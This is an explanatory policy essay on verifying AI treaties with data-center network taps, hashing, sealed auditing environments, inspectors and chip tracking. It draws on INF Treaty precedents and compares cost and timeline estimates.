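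The Verifier might also be able to detect training, because pods that train a model send few answers over the frontend network. If 156 pods nearly stopped sending answers at the same time and resumed a month later, the Verifier could guess that about 40,000 accelerators had trained a model, and estimate the computation at 4 × 10^25 operations. The Prover would have to disclose such a run anyway if the treaty required states to declare them, but if the treaty only restricted which models states could use, the Prover would be revealing information that verification didn't require.

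Cankaya suggests that the forwarding stage, which removes hidden signals from the Verifier's light, could also send the hashes in batches or at random times. This would hide the exact timing of the traffic but not the total number of hashes sent in a day.

A fixed reporting rate would hide the number as well. For example, each pod's tap could send one hash a second, covering that second's traffic. A busy pod and an idle one would then look the same. But a hash from the busy pod would cover about 100 megabytes, and an auditor would need all of that data to check a single answer.

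A Merkle tree would avoid this problem. The tap could arrange an hour's hashes in a tree with a fixed number of places, fill the unused places with dummy values, and send only the final hash. The Verifier would pick places at random, and the auditing environment would skip the dummies without revealing which places held them. If a pod used 30% of its places, 10,000 picks would yield about 3,000 real checks. Cankaya leaves open how to group packets for hashing, so states could choose a scheme like this.

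The Prover could also reveal information through its index of records. Cankaya allows a public version with labels such as "prompt completion" or "file download", which would help the Verifier choose what to examine. The labels would also show how often the pod downloads files and roughly how long its answers are. A Prover with sensitive work might prefer to keep the whole index inside the auditing environment and accept a larger random sample.

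The Verifier would learn about the hardware at any reporting rate, because it has to know how many accelerators there are and where they are to check that the taps cover all of them. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, that such information could show how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work. An inventory would also help an enemy choose targets in a war. Satellites and trade records already reveal part of this information, and under a mutual agreement both states would have to disclose theirs. But a state that had exaggerated its capacity would lose more from an accurate count. Gaps in the hashes could also show how often a state's equipment breaks down.

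Verdicts reveal little if they are nearly always the same. When an audit has a probability p of failing, its result carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

If one of a verdict's two possible results has a probability of 0.1%, each verdict carries about 0.011 bits of information on average, so 3,000 independent verdicts carry about 34 bits in total. If both results were equally likely, the 3,000 verdicts would carry 3,000 bits.

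How much the verdicts reveal therefore depends heavily on the question they answer. If each verdict showed whether a record came from training or inference, 3,000 random checks a day would usually let the Verifier estimate the share of training records to within two percentage points and track how it changed. Daley warns that even reports of totals may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. The Prover would be safer with a question that an honest state always answers the same way, such as whether the work follows the rules.

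Secret tests are risky for the same reason. The Verifier might supply a test that was supposed to detect fraud but instead failed any request that mentioned submarines. Even pass-or-fail results can reveal a lot, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of a million possibilities.

The Prover also has to consider what a rival could work out years later with better AI. Daley points out that the rival could combine old reports with satellite images, scientific publications, and data on power use and hiring. A constant stream of hashes offers some protection, because future analysis can't recover a pattern that was never in the stream.

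### Guessing the data behind a hash

A hash hides data only from someone who cannot guess the data. If a pod downloaded the weights of an open model, the Verifier could get the same weights from the internet, split them into packets, hash them in groups of 150, and look for those hashes in the list from the tap. The file might start anywhere within a group, so the Verifier would have to try 150 starting points, which would take little computation. A match would confirm which model the Prover had loaded and when. The Verifier could use the same method to look for a document it suspected the Prover's spies had stolen.

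The Verifier does not need the exact data. If it knows everything in a group except 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values, a graphics card that computes 10 billion hashes a second could try them all in under two minutes. With 80 unknown bits, the same card would need about four million years.

Some traffic is safe because it happens to be hard to guess. Chatbot messages often carry long random identifiers, traffic from many users is mixed together, and encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key. But a pod with little other traffic that loads a public file over an unencrypted link may have none of these protections.

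The remedy is the same as for commitments to short records, which is to add a secret random value, r, to the data before hashing it:

commitment = H(r ‖ data)

Here H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the data follows directly after r. If r has 256 random bits and is new each time, guessing is impossible in practice. The Prover would need to store only 32 extra bytes for each group of 150 packets, which takes up about 30,000 bytes.

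In a network tap, the Verifier's own processor calculates the hash, so it should not also choose r. If it did, it could take r from a list that its government already had, and the Verifier could again test guesses against the hashes. The Prover should supply r instead, or the two states could generate it with a coin flip and keep it inside the building. The Verifier's processor would know r, but the Prover would still check that the processor sent out only hashes.

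Cankaya's working paper describes a tap that hashes packet contents, but it does not mention adding a secret random value. It does suggest using random numbers to capture extra evidence about a model's intermediate calculations, but the Verifier would supply those numbers, so they would not stop it from checking guesses about packet contents against the hashes. Adding a secret value would be a small change to the design, and the Prover should insist on it before anyone builds the device.

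### Deliberate faults

The Prover checks everything a device sends out, but a subverted device can still leak information by failing in particular cases. For example, one of the Verifier's computers in the auditing environment could be programmed to return the wrong verdict if it found a military plan. The parties' verdicts would then differ, so nothing would leave the environment, and the Verifier could treat the missing verdict as a prearranged signal. Each fault leaks one bit, so the agreed limit on faults (the fault budget) also limits the leak.

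A spoiled verdict can convey at least one bit, and more when there are many verdicts to choose from. If the environment releases 3,000 separate verdicts a day, the choice of which one to spoil can convey almost 12 bits. If three faults a day are allowed, there are about 4.5 billion ways to choose the three spoiled verdicts, enough to convey 32 bits a day. If the environment releases only one combined verdict a day and three faults a month are allowed, a 30-day month has only 4,526 possible patterns, including those with fewer faults, which can convey about 12 bits a month.

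| What the Verifier wants | Size | Three faults a day, 3,000 separate verdicts a day | Three faults a month, one combined verdict a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-terabyte model | 8 trillion bits | 680 million years | 55 billion years |
| Two pages about a training method | 48,000 bits | 4 years | 330 years |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 8 days | 21 months |
| Whether a pod does military work | 1 bit | One fault | One fault |

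An encryption key may be worth waiting for, because the Verifier could already have intercepted files that the key unlocks. The Prover should keep such keys out of the auditing environment wherever it can.

Equipment can fail even when nobody is cheating, so a tight budget could lead to constant investigations. To reduce these, the parties could repeat a failed check inside the environment and release the combined verdict at a fixed time. Most accidental errors would disappear on the second attempt, and nobody outside would learn of them. Cankaya does not specify how much leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable.

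An alarm can carry a hidden message in the same way. Cankaya would let the Verifier install sensors that check for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers and send out only an alarm. A deliberate false alarm could reveal one bit of information. The sensors would also be a good disguise for spying equipment, since both would listen for stray signals from the servers.

### Compromised inspectors and suppliers

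A person could smuggle out far more data than a faulty device could leak. A one-terabyte model fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which a single inspector, guard or technician might carry out in a pocket. Cankaya suggests that the Prover could require inspection teams to include people from diverse backgrounds, who would watch one another.

A compromised supplier is less dangerous without an inspector's help. The supplier could hide a trojan in a network tap, but the trojan would still need a way to get stolen data past the Prover's checks. The trojan might save secrets in hidden memory until a cooperating inspector took the tap away as a laboratory sample.

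As with nuclear inspection devices, the Prover will not want to hand over equipment that has processed its secrets. The states could examine used devices together inside the Prover's territory and destroy them there afterward. For the examination, the Verifier would have to bring in its laboratory equipment, which the Prover would also want to check.

### Leaks to the Prover and leaks to the Verifier

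Hidden signals can also travel from the monitored cluster to the Prover, and Cankaya tolerates much more of this. The Prover already owns the secrets, so the signals matter only if they would make cheating worthwhile. At the estimated 100 bits a second for a protected frontend link, getting a large model out of the cluster would take too long to be useful, so the Prover would gain little from secretly training one.

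Cankaya wants a far stricter limit in the auditing environment, because even a few bits leaked to the Verifier could matter. A subverted computer can select which bits to leak, and the government that subverted it may have programmed it in advance to answer a specific question. A few random bits from a model's weights, by contrast, would be useless to a rival.

Cankaya's tolerance for leaks to the Prover makes sense when the concern is hidden training, but it is harder to defend when the concern is forbidden uses of a model. At 100 bits a second, a 500-word answer can leave the cluster in about four minutes, so a hidden model could still help plan a cyberattack or advise a general. If the treaty bans such uses, the states would have to make the leak rate much lower or find another way to keep hidden models out of the cluster.

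### Choices for military computing

The transparency-security tradeoff is most severe for military work. Harack and colleagues call it the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war.

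Some technologies make this problem worse than others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley also uses, compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place, and are fairly easy to identify from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it may stand in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers in between. They are as hard to hide as a silo, but the same cluster may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day.

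States could apply the same checks to military and civilian data centers. This would make the agreement most valuable, because the Prover could not move forbidden work to a declared site that nobody checked. It would also give the Verifier's computers access to secret military records, even if only inside a sealed environment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks confidential computing can already verify low-sensitivity work on a limited scale, but that verifying extremely sensitive work would require serious investment in data center security. States are therefore unlikely to start with full coverage.

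Exempting military sites would be easier to negotiate, but a cheater could use them for forbidden work. The damage would depend on how many accelerators were exempt. At the rate in the earlier example, 10,000 accelerators could perform 10^25 operations in 29 days, while 1,000 would need about 290 days and 100 would need almost eight years. A limit on exempt accelerators would have to cover all exempt sites together, in case the Prover could train one model across several of them. The Verifier would also have to confirm the number of accelerators in buildings it could not enter. An exemption would weaken a ban on uses such as cyberattacks even more, because armies and intelligence agencies are among those most likely to carry them out.

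As a compromise, states could put military work in separate facilities. The Verifier could then check civilian data centers thoroughly without coming near military secrets. Harack and colleagues list a related best practice, keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. The military facilities could have looser rules, such as a cap on accelerators, occasional memory wipes, and a long delay before any audit. If these facilities stayed small, an agreement to limit large training runs would keep most of its value.

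Separation has military drawbacks, though. The Prover would show its rival which buildings to watch or attack, and its armed forces could no longer borrow commercial computing power in a crisis. A sudden rise in activity would also be easier to notice in a building that does only military work than in one that also does commercial work. Separate facilities still look like the best choice for a first agreement on large training runs, provided both states can accept a low cap on the accelerators inside them.

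### The lesson of the 1963 test-ban talks

Daley mainly objects that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

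Science could not settle which number was right, because each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. Inspections also created opportunities for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and other matters, and they failed to agree on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such intrusive checks.

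Opponents of a full ban could also exploit real technical doubts. An explosion inside a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Whether this would help a cheater, and how much, depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other evidence the test might leave. Opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, then insist that any remaining possibility of cheating made the treaty unacceptable.

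Daley expects AI negotiations to fall into a loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what its rival can see, which leaves the rival with more doubt about whether that state is cheating. Opponents in the rival state use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. Progress in AI speeds up the loop, because software that is better at finding forbidden training is also better at extracting secrets from the same evidence.

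The designers reply that only agreed outputs leave the site. Cankaya writes that the network device's job is to send hashes to the Verifier "and nothing else", and that the Prover can observe every bit. An article in Lawfare makes the same case for privacy-preserving computation in general, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only a result it can verify. Some Chinese experts are optimistic too. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

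This reply weakens Daley's loop in one important place. In 1963, going from three inspections to seven would have meant four more visits by foreigners. With a combined verdict, the Verifier could go from 3,000 checks to 30,000 and catch violations a tenth as large. The auditing environment would process more of the Prover's data, but it would still have to send the Verifier only a pass or a fail.

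Even with this reply, the inventory would still reveal the Prover's capacity, and people would still have to inspect the building to make sure that no other signal could get out. Those inspections would raise much the same fears as the ones proposed in 1963. Hashes from declared data centers cannot rule out a secret one elsewhere, and a treaty's opponents could always claim that someone had hidden a trojan in the equipment. Daley notes that even with a well-designed zero-knowledge proof, a government would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

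Daley's own proposals would slow the loop without ending it. One, which he calls filterability, would require that the inspected state be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Network tap designs nearly meet this requirement for the hashes themselves, but Daley considers it "conjecture" whether monitoring of frontier AI computing as a whole could meet it against a hostile state. He also wants independent experts to test claims about evasion, using methods both sides agreed on in advance, so that opponents cannot invent a new technical objection whenever a deal is close.

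Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that rivals can test methods before they agree on a treaty. The group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI researchers would have to work much faster, in short cycles that could begin with separate national tests or unofficial cooperation.

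Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, argue that verification could expand the scope for US-China cooperation on risks that cross borders. They examine how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. Concrete claims should also help states protect their secrets, because proving that no training run exceeded 10^25 operations takes much less evidence than proving that a state develops AI responsibly.

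Joint research could itself expose sensitive information. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) considered this danger in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and judged verification research a suitable area for rivals to work on together. A first joint test of leakage could use invented workloads, so it would not need any real secrets. Engineers could run these workloads on a small cluster for a month and give analysts from both countries only the hashes, the hardware inventory and the verdicts. The analysts would then try to work out what the cluster had been doing.

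## Installing and guarding the hardware inside a data center

A leakage test with invented workloads could use a small rented cluster, but under a treaty the equipment would go into a working data center that the Prover owns and where its technicians work throughout the day. Every check then depends on the devices being in the right place and on no cable bypassing them. Cankaya's working paper starts from a system that is already running and leaves its secure setup out of scope, but published designs describe the finished system in enough detail to show what an installation would involve.

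| Step | What published designs say |
|---|---|
| Declare the site and its chips | Inspectors count the chips and set up cameras |
| Divide the site into pods | The states negotiate the size of each pod |
| Close all other connections | Use filters, enclosures and jammers, though nobody mass-produces suitable ones |
| Fit the devices | Where the devices go, but not how to install or power them securely |
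| Test the devices jointly | Tests should reveal common false alarms, but there is no pass mark |
| Seal the devices | Seals are one layer of protection among several |
| Begin reporting | What the taps send, but not where the Verifier receives it |

### From the declaration to the first report

The Prover would first declare the site's floor plan and the serial number of every accelerator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already requires similar details about nuclear plants. According to Baker, the inspectors compare the declared design with the building during and after construction, and sometimes use equipment that can detect changes to a room or find other rooms underground.

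Counting the chips would be quick. The example data center has 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each. If an inspector needs a minute per server, ten inspectors could check them all in about 21 hours, or three working days. Such inspections could start immediately if states allowed access, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The inspectors would then leave cameras behind to make sure no declared chip left the building.

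Next, technicians would divide the site into pods by disconnecting the backend cables between them. They could also cap the speed of each pod's remaining link. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a pod of 128 chips that communicate quickly with one another but have only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry a chatbot's answers but not the weight changes that machines exchange when they train a model together.

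Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each change is two bytes. Sending one full set of changes over a link of 1 gigabit a second would take about 4.4 hours, so communication alone would take about five years for 10,000 training steps. But if the Prover found a way to exchange changes only once every 100 steps, communication would take less than three weeks. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of distributed training to improve, so states could not rely on the cap alone.

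Closing the other connections starts with unplugging spare network ports and removing wireless equipment. Unintended channels are harder to close. A program can encode a message by varying how much power a server draws, and someone with a meter elsewhere on the power line could read it. The radio waves and sound that servers give off can also carry messages. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the fastest of these channels, and thinks keeping hidden signals below a few kilobits a second is much more achievable than stopping them completely.

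A standard formula from information theory gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the maximum rate in bits a second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal's strength divided by the noise's. If the band is a million hertz wide and the noise is 1,000 times as strong as the signal, the limit is about 1,400 bits a second. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 180 years.

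The Verifier can weaken the signal with enclosures and power-line filters, or add noise with jammers. Cankaya recommends combining filters with look-through jamming, in which a jammer pauses now and then to listen for other signals. Governments already have rooms and filters that leak almost nothing, but manufacturers make the filters in small numbers, mostly assembling and testing them by hand. A data center would need cheaper filters that can be mass-produced. The Prover might also suspect the jammers of sending out its secrets. Russian engineers rejected radio noise for their warhead-inspection device for much the same reason.

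The Prover will want to examine the monitors before anyone installs them. The INF Treaty of 1987 offers a useful procedure. The host country examined the inspectors' equipment at the airport while the inspectors watched, and the equipment stayed in tamper-proof containers in a storeroom that neither side could open alone.

Cankaya lists how to install the taps securely as an open question. The Verifier's technicians would be handling cables that carry the Prover's secrets, while the Prover's technicians could add a hidden path around the tap. A reasonable compromise would be for the Prover's technicians to do the work while the Verifier's experts watch every connection. Something similar happened under the INF Treaty at Magna, Utah, where an American team wired up the Soviet monitoring equipment with help from Soviet inspectors.

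How to power the taps and the auditing environment is also an open question. A Prover that controls a tap's electricity could switch the tap off or cause errors with brief voltage changes. A tap with its own power line could leak data through it. The INF Treaty let inspectors install their own main and backup power sources, and doing the same for network taps would be fairly easy. If each tap used 100 watts, the example data center's 390 taps would need 39 kilowatts, which a small generator could supply. But the wires from the generator would run through the whole building, so both states would want filters on them.

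In the joint test, the states could run workloads known to both and compare the hashes. They could then unplug a cable, swap an optical splitter or send undeclared traffic to check whether the monitors detect it. Cankaya wants tests to identify typical false alarms but does not say what result would be good enough to begin. The states should agree on that result in writing before the equipment arrives.

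After the tests, the pods would wipe their memory to remove any hidden model left from before the agreement. Inspectors would seal and photograph the monitors, and transmission of the hashes would begin. The Verifier might receive them at an office in or near the data center, though Cankaya leaves the location open. Since the Prover could cut the link or drop some hashes, the working paper suggests that each tap could also sign a running summary of everything it has sent.

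### What to watch and what to sample

Cankaya divides physical monitoring into things that need constant attention and things that inspectors can check at random.

| Watch continuously | Inspect at random |
|---|---|
| Who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch | Splitters, isolators and other optical parts |
| Radio and sound from the servers | Whether the radio and sound sensors work as agreed |
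| The cables of the taps and sensors | Who made each monitoring or auditing device |
| The outside perimeter | Any anti-tamper seals |

The division makes sense because some violations leave no lasting evidence. A technician could unplug a cable, copy a file and plug the cable back in, and an inspector the next day would find nothing wrong. But a broken seal or an altered splitter is likely to stay that way until somebody replaces it.

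Checking a small sample of the items in the right-hand column can be enough to detect widespread tampering. Suppose inspectors examine the seals on 20 of the 390 taps each month. If the Prover has broken into 40 taps to hide 10,000 accelerators, there is an 89% chance that the first month's sample includes at least one of them. If it has broken into only one tap, the chance is 5% in the first month and about 47% over a year. These figures assume that the inspectors recognize any broken seal they examine.

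Seals would be less useful on the servers. At the failure rate Meta reported for training Llama 3, the example data center would have about 48 unexpected hardware failures a day. Technicians would have to break seals so often that a broken one would be weak evidence of tampering. Seals would be better suited to the taps and cable ducts, which rarely need work, and cameras and escorts to the servers. Guards would also have to track discarded parts, since someone could smuggle a model out of the building on a storage drive reported as failed.

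The cameras might expose secrets by recording a screen, a label or the faces of intelligence officers. Cankaya does not say who would see the pictures. The states could point the cameras only at the monitors, cables and doors, and keep the recordings on site unless an alarm went off.

### Why tamper evidence is the proposed standard

A tamper-proof device would have to withstand any attack by a government that owns the building and can practice on copies of the device, while a tamper-evident one only has to ensure that an attack leaves a mark the attacker cannot remove before someone notices. Cankaya thinks full protection against tampering is unlikely in the near future, if ever, because nobody fully knows what the most capable states can do. Ansari proposes tamper evidence as the standard for AI hardware and compares it with the IAEA's approach.

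The IAEA keeps stored nuclear material in sealed containers, in view of its cameras, or both. If the seals and recordings show that nobody has touched the material since the last count, inspectors can rely on that count. Baker notes that the agency's seals have features that are hard to copy, so a cheater cannot simply break a seal and replace it. An electronic device can have a similar feature, called a physically unclonable function, which depends on tiny accidental differences between chips.

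Tamper evidence would not stop a Prover from leaving the agreement and ripping out the monitors, but the Verifier would know at once that the agreement was over. Someone also has to check the seals, so the equipment would need cameras, sensors or guards for as long as it was in use.

Guards from a single country would worry the other side. Cankaya suggests vetted guards of diverse backgrounds, because one government would find it harder to recruit them all. Each shift could include someone from the Prover, someone from the Verifier and perhaps someone from a third country. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, every inspector was a citizen of the inspecting state, and the host's escorts watched them. The host could also reject anyone the other side proposed to station at its missile plant.

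Inspectors can take some parts away for laboratory study without warning. Glass splitters and fibers keep no record of the light that has passed through them, so the Prover could let them leave the building after confirming that they contained no electronics. A hash processor that has handled secret traffic, however, would have to stay on site.

### Inspectors at the gates of missile plants

The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted the other's permanent monitoring equipment at a weapons plant for years. The INF Treaty let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's territory, day and night, for up to 13 years. The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the arrangement. The United States sent 24 people to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers northeast of Moscow, and the Soviet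 Union sent 21 to Magna.

The inspectors could patrol the fence and check what came out, but they could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk, they were looking for the banned SS-20 missile. The factory still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25. At Magna, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile, Soviet inspectors could stop, weigh and measure any vehicle above a certain size.

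The Americans could also choose eight canisters a year at random and look inside. If 100 canisters had left in a year, five of them containing banned missiles, the inspectors would have had about a 35% chance of finding at least one. That might have deterred a government with a lot to lose from discovery.

For the other canisters, the United States planned to use an X-ray machine called CargoScan. The Soviets objected to several details, including its safety procedures and how it stored data on tape. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), they wanted to be sure the machine photographed only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions. Network taps are supposed to solve the same problem of proving compliance without revealing secrets.

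The dispute escalated on 1 March 1990, when American inspectors wanted to scan a railcar but the Soviets did not accept that CargoScan was ready for use. The railcar stayed in the American compound for more than a week. The Soviets then took it away and sent out two more, and none of the three was scanned. The inspectors measured the missiles by hand and looked inside one canister, and the US secretary of state sent an official protest. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and the machine was working by the end of March.

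The treaty survived partly because the inspectors had a simpler method to fall back on. Negotiators on AI could copy this by agreeing on a backup for each device. For example, if a tap was out of service or in dispute, the pod behind it could stop work or have its memory wiped before it started again.

The precedent also gives reason to doubt that installation will be quick. CargoScan began regular work 21 months after the first inspectors arrived, though part of the delay came from constructing its building and negotiating its use. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that officials had already concluded that the United States sometimes engaged in technological "overkill" and that complex instruments caused delays. Cankaya hopes to deploy taps within weeks or months, which seems possible only if the two states have already tested the equipment and agreed on the manual.

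Missile plants were also much easier to monitor than data centers. A missile is several meters long and has to leave through a gate, while a stolen or forbidden model can leave on a memory card or over a fiber-optic cable. A person can recognize the wrong missile by looking into its canister, but nobody can identify a model by looking at a server. A forbidden training run might also finish without anything unusual leaving the building.

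The INF inspectors stayed outside the factory, whereas network taps would sit next to the Prover's most sensitive equipment and handle its data. An AI agreement might also cover hundreds of data centers, most of which would regularly receive new servers. The INF Treaty covered one plant in each country, and Baker counts only three plants that ever had this kind of permanent monitoring. The INF experience is good evidence that rivals can tolerate foreign inspectors and equipment for years, but little evidence that they would tolerate them inside the building.

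### Who would own and run the equipment

Since neither state would trust the other's chips, the Verifier would own the hash processors, and the Prover would own the equipment that checks and forwards the hashes. Either state could supply the splitters and fibers, as long as both could test them.

The INF Treaty divided the work similarly. It let the inspecting state install, repair and replace its own monitoring equipment, and barred the host from interfering with it. The host prepared the ground and supplied materials such as concrete and lumber, and the inspecting state paid. Under the later START treaty, inspectors could also keep spare parts at the plant, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*.

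Spare parts would matter even more in a data center. If a tap fails, its pod goes offline and earns nothing until somebody replaces the tap. The Prover would not want to wait for a foreign technician to get a visa, and the Verifier would not want the Prover to repair the device alone. The best solution is probably to keep tested spares in a room with two locks, have a few of the Verifier's technicians live nearby, and replace whole devices instead of repairing them. Either state could take randomly chosen spares to its own laboratory, because spares have never handled secrets.

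Many data centers belong to private companies, so governments would need legal authority to bring foreign inspectors in. The United States has done this before, at the Magna plant owned by Hercules, a private company. For data centers in other countries, the host government would also be involved. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that the two superpowers alone were legally responsible for carrying out the treaty, but they needed the consent of other countries to inspect missiles stationed there.

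An international body could run the system instead, supplying guards and the third set of computers that Cankaya wants in each auditing environment. This would especially help countries without a chip industry, which could not build their own monitors. But the body's staff would be citizens of some country, and both the United States and China would worry about whom they really worked for.

For a first agreement between two rivals, direct inspection looks simpler, since each state would rely on its own people and devices. The two states would still need a permanent forum to settle disputes. The INF Treaty had a joint commission in Geneva, which worked out many details of the monitoring equipment after inspections had begun. If more countries joined, an international body could take over the routine work while the two largest powers kept the right to inspect each other directly.

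### Data centers that nobody declared

Taps monitor only the buildings where they are installed. If the Prover keeps 10,000 accelerators in a secret data center, that site can perform 10^25 operations in 29 days while every hash from the declared sites is correct. The states therefore need a way to account for chips outside the declared sites, which Cankaya's design does not cover.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of mainly searching for secret buildings. Buildings can be hard to find, and distributed training could let many small ones work together. The most advanced AI chips come from relatively few factories, so it should be easier to count them at the source and follow them from there. The basic calculation is

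missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in storage or transit − chips destroyed

Factory monitors would have to count the finished chips, sellers would have to report each buyer, and inspectors would have to confirm where the chips ended up. Operators would have to keep broken chips until someone had recorded their destruction, because otherwise the Prover could report 10,000 working accelerators as scrap.

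Small errors in the records would matter. If factories have made 5 million accelerators and the records are accurate to within 0.5%, the Prover could hide 25,000 accelerators, enough to perform 10^25 operations in under 12 days. The records would have to be accurate to within 0.02% to limit the number hidden to 1,000, which would take about 290 days to perform the same number of operations.

Chips sold before the agreement are the hardest to count, because some have been resold several times or smuggled. The first count would depend on what states declared, and inspectors could confirm only the chips they saw. Future production is easier to monitor, but each state would have to let inspectors from its rival or a third party into its chip factories. Ansari warns that this approach works best while a few factories make most of the chips, and that this period may end around the time the verification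 hardware is ready.

Location checks on new chips could help between inspections, but somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart also point out that export controls make tracking easier by keeping most chips in fewer countries. But the controls also give the excluded countries a reason to build their own supply chain, which inspectors would then have to cover too.

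Intelligence agencies would have to look for what was missing from the records. Unexplained purchases of cooling equipment or power transformers could point to a hidden site, and so could a group of AI engineers who suddenly stopped publishing. Baker gives the example of Syria, which said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA mentioned this mismatch in a report that concluded Syria had very likely tried to build a secret nuclear reactor.

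A suspicion is not enough to accuse another government, so inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared places at short notice. Some IAEA agreements give inspectors access to nearly any location, where they can swab surfaces for particles of nuclear material. AI chips leave no such trace, so if the Prover removed the servers in time, inspectors might find only an empty hall with an unusually large power supply. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff would then be especially important, because a secret data center needs people to build and run it.

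### How long it would take and what it would cost

Published estimates run from immediate to the better part of a decade, mainly because they describe very different things.

| What would be ready | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and set up cameras | Immediately, if states allow access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| A demonstration of the Secure Gateway Device | A few months for a small team |
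| One design for a FlexHEG device that fits existing chips | Less than two years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Verification of rules on data center computing, including secret work | About five years of serious effort |
| Widespread computation meters inside AI chips | 5.5 to 8 years (Ansari) |

The estimate of a few months comes from Cankaya and his coauthors on the Secure Gateway Device, and the estimate of five years comes from Harack and colleagues. They are compatible because the first is for a demonstration and the second is for a full system. A demonstration needs only two servers and a tap, and nobody has to guard them. Five engineers at $200,000 a year each could work on it for six months for $500,000. A full system also needs mass-produced filters and enclosures, auditing computers from several suppliers, years of attempts to break it, and agreement on who may enter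 which room. More engineers can speed up some of this work, but the two governments have to negotiate the agreement themselves.

Guards could cost as much as the devices. Suppose a site needs 30 resident inspectors and guards, as many as each side could have under the INF Treaty, and each costs $300,000 a year including housing and travel. The team would cost $9 million a year, or $45 million over five years, which is slightly more than 1% of the example data center's $4 billion cost. Cankaya would like the whole system to stay under 1%. A site with 5,000 accelerators, worth about $200 million, would pay 4.5% of its value every year for the same team. Small sites would need cameras and surprise visits instead, or states could ban them from holding advanced AI chips.

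Baker is more optimistic about inspections alone, estimating that their direct costs would be similar to or lower than those states accept for nuclear nonproliferation. But the estimate is for monitoring mechanisms inside the chips, which would need occasional inspection, and does not include permanent guards around network taps.

Current projects are still prototypes and plans. Besides building its pilot system, Amodo Design has begun early experiments with memory wiping. Cankaya, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is still revising the overall design and asks specialists to point out its mistakes. The working paper lists building an active warden with its logic fixed in an FPGA as one of the engineering tasks most ready to start.

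The Hardware AI Governance Lab at the University of Oxford, hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, planned to release its first hardware design profile in late 2026. The profile would be useful if it settled some of the open questions about installation and power, but working proof-of-concept systems would come later.

Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people discussed what to build first. They mostly agreed on a minimal system, and several wanted to build small demonstrations from ordinary parts. They had to choose between programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, and FPGAs, which are more secure. Cankaya reports that the field was tiny and short of money and skilled people, and that mainland China had essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties. The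 recent paper by Shih and colleagues suggests this has begun to change.

The Oxford lab's members include Harack, Trager, Cankaya, Petrie and Thiergart, who between them helped write most of the main proposals for this hardware. They can coordinate easily, but they may overlook the same flaws. Before a government spends millions on guards and taps, it should pay engineers from outside this group to try to defeat a prototype.
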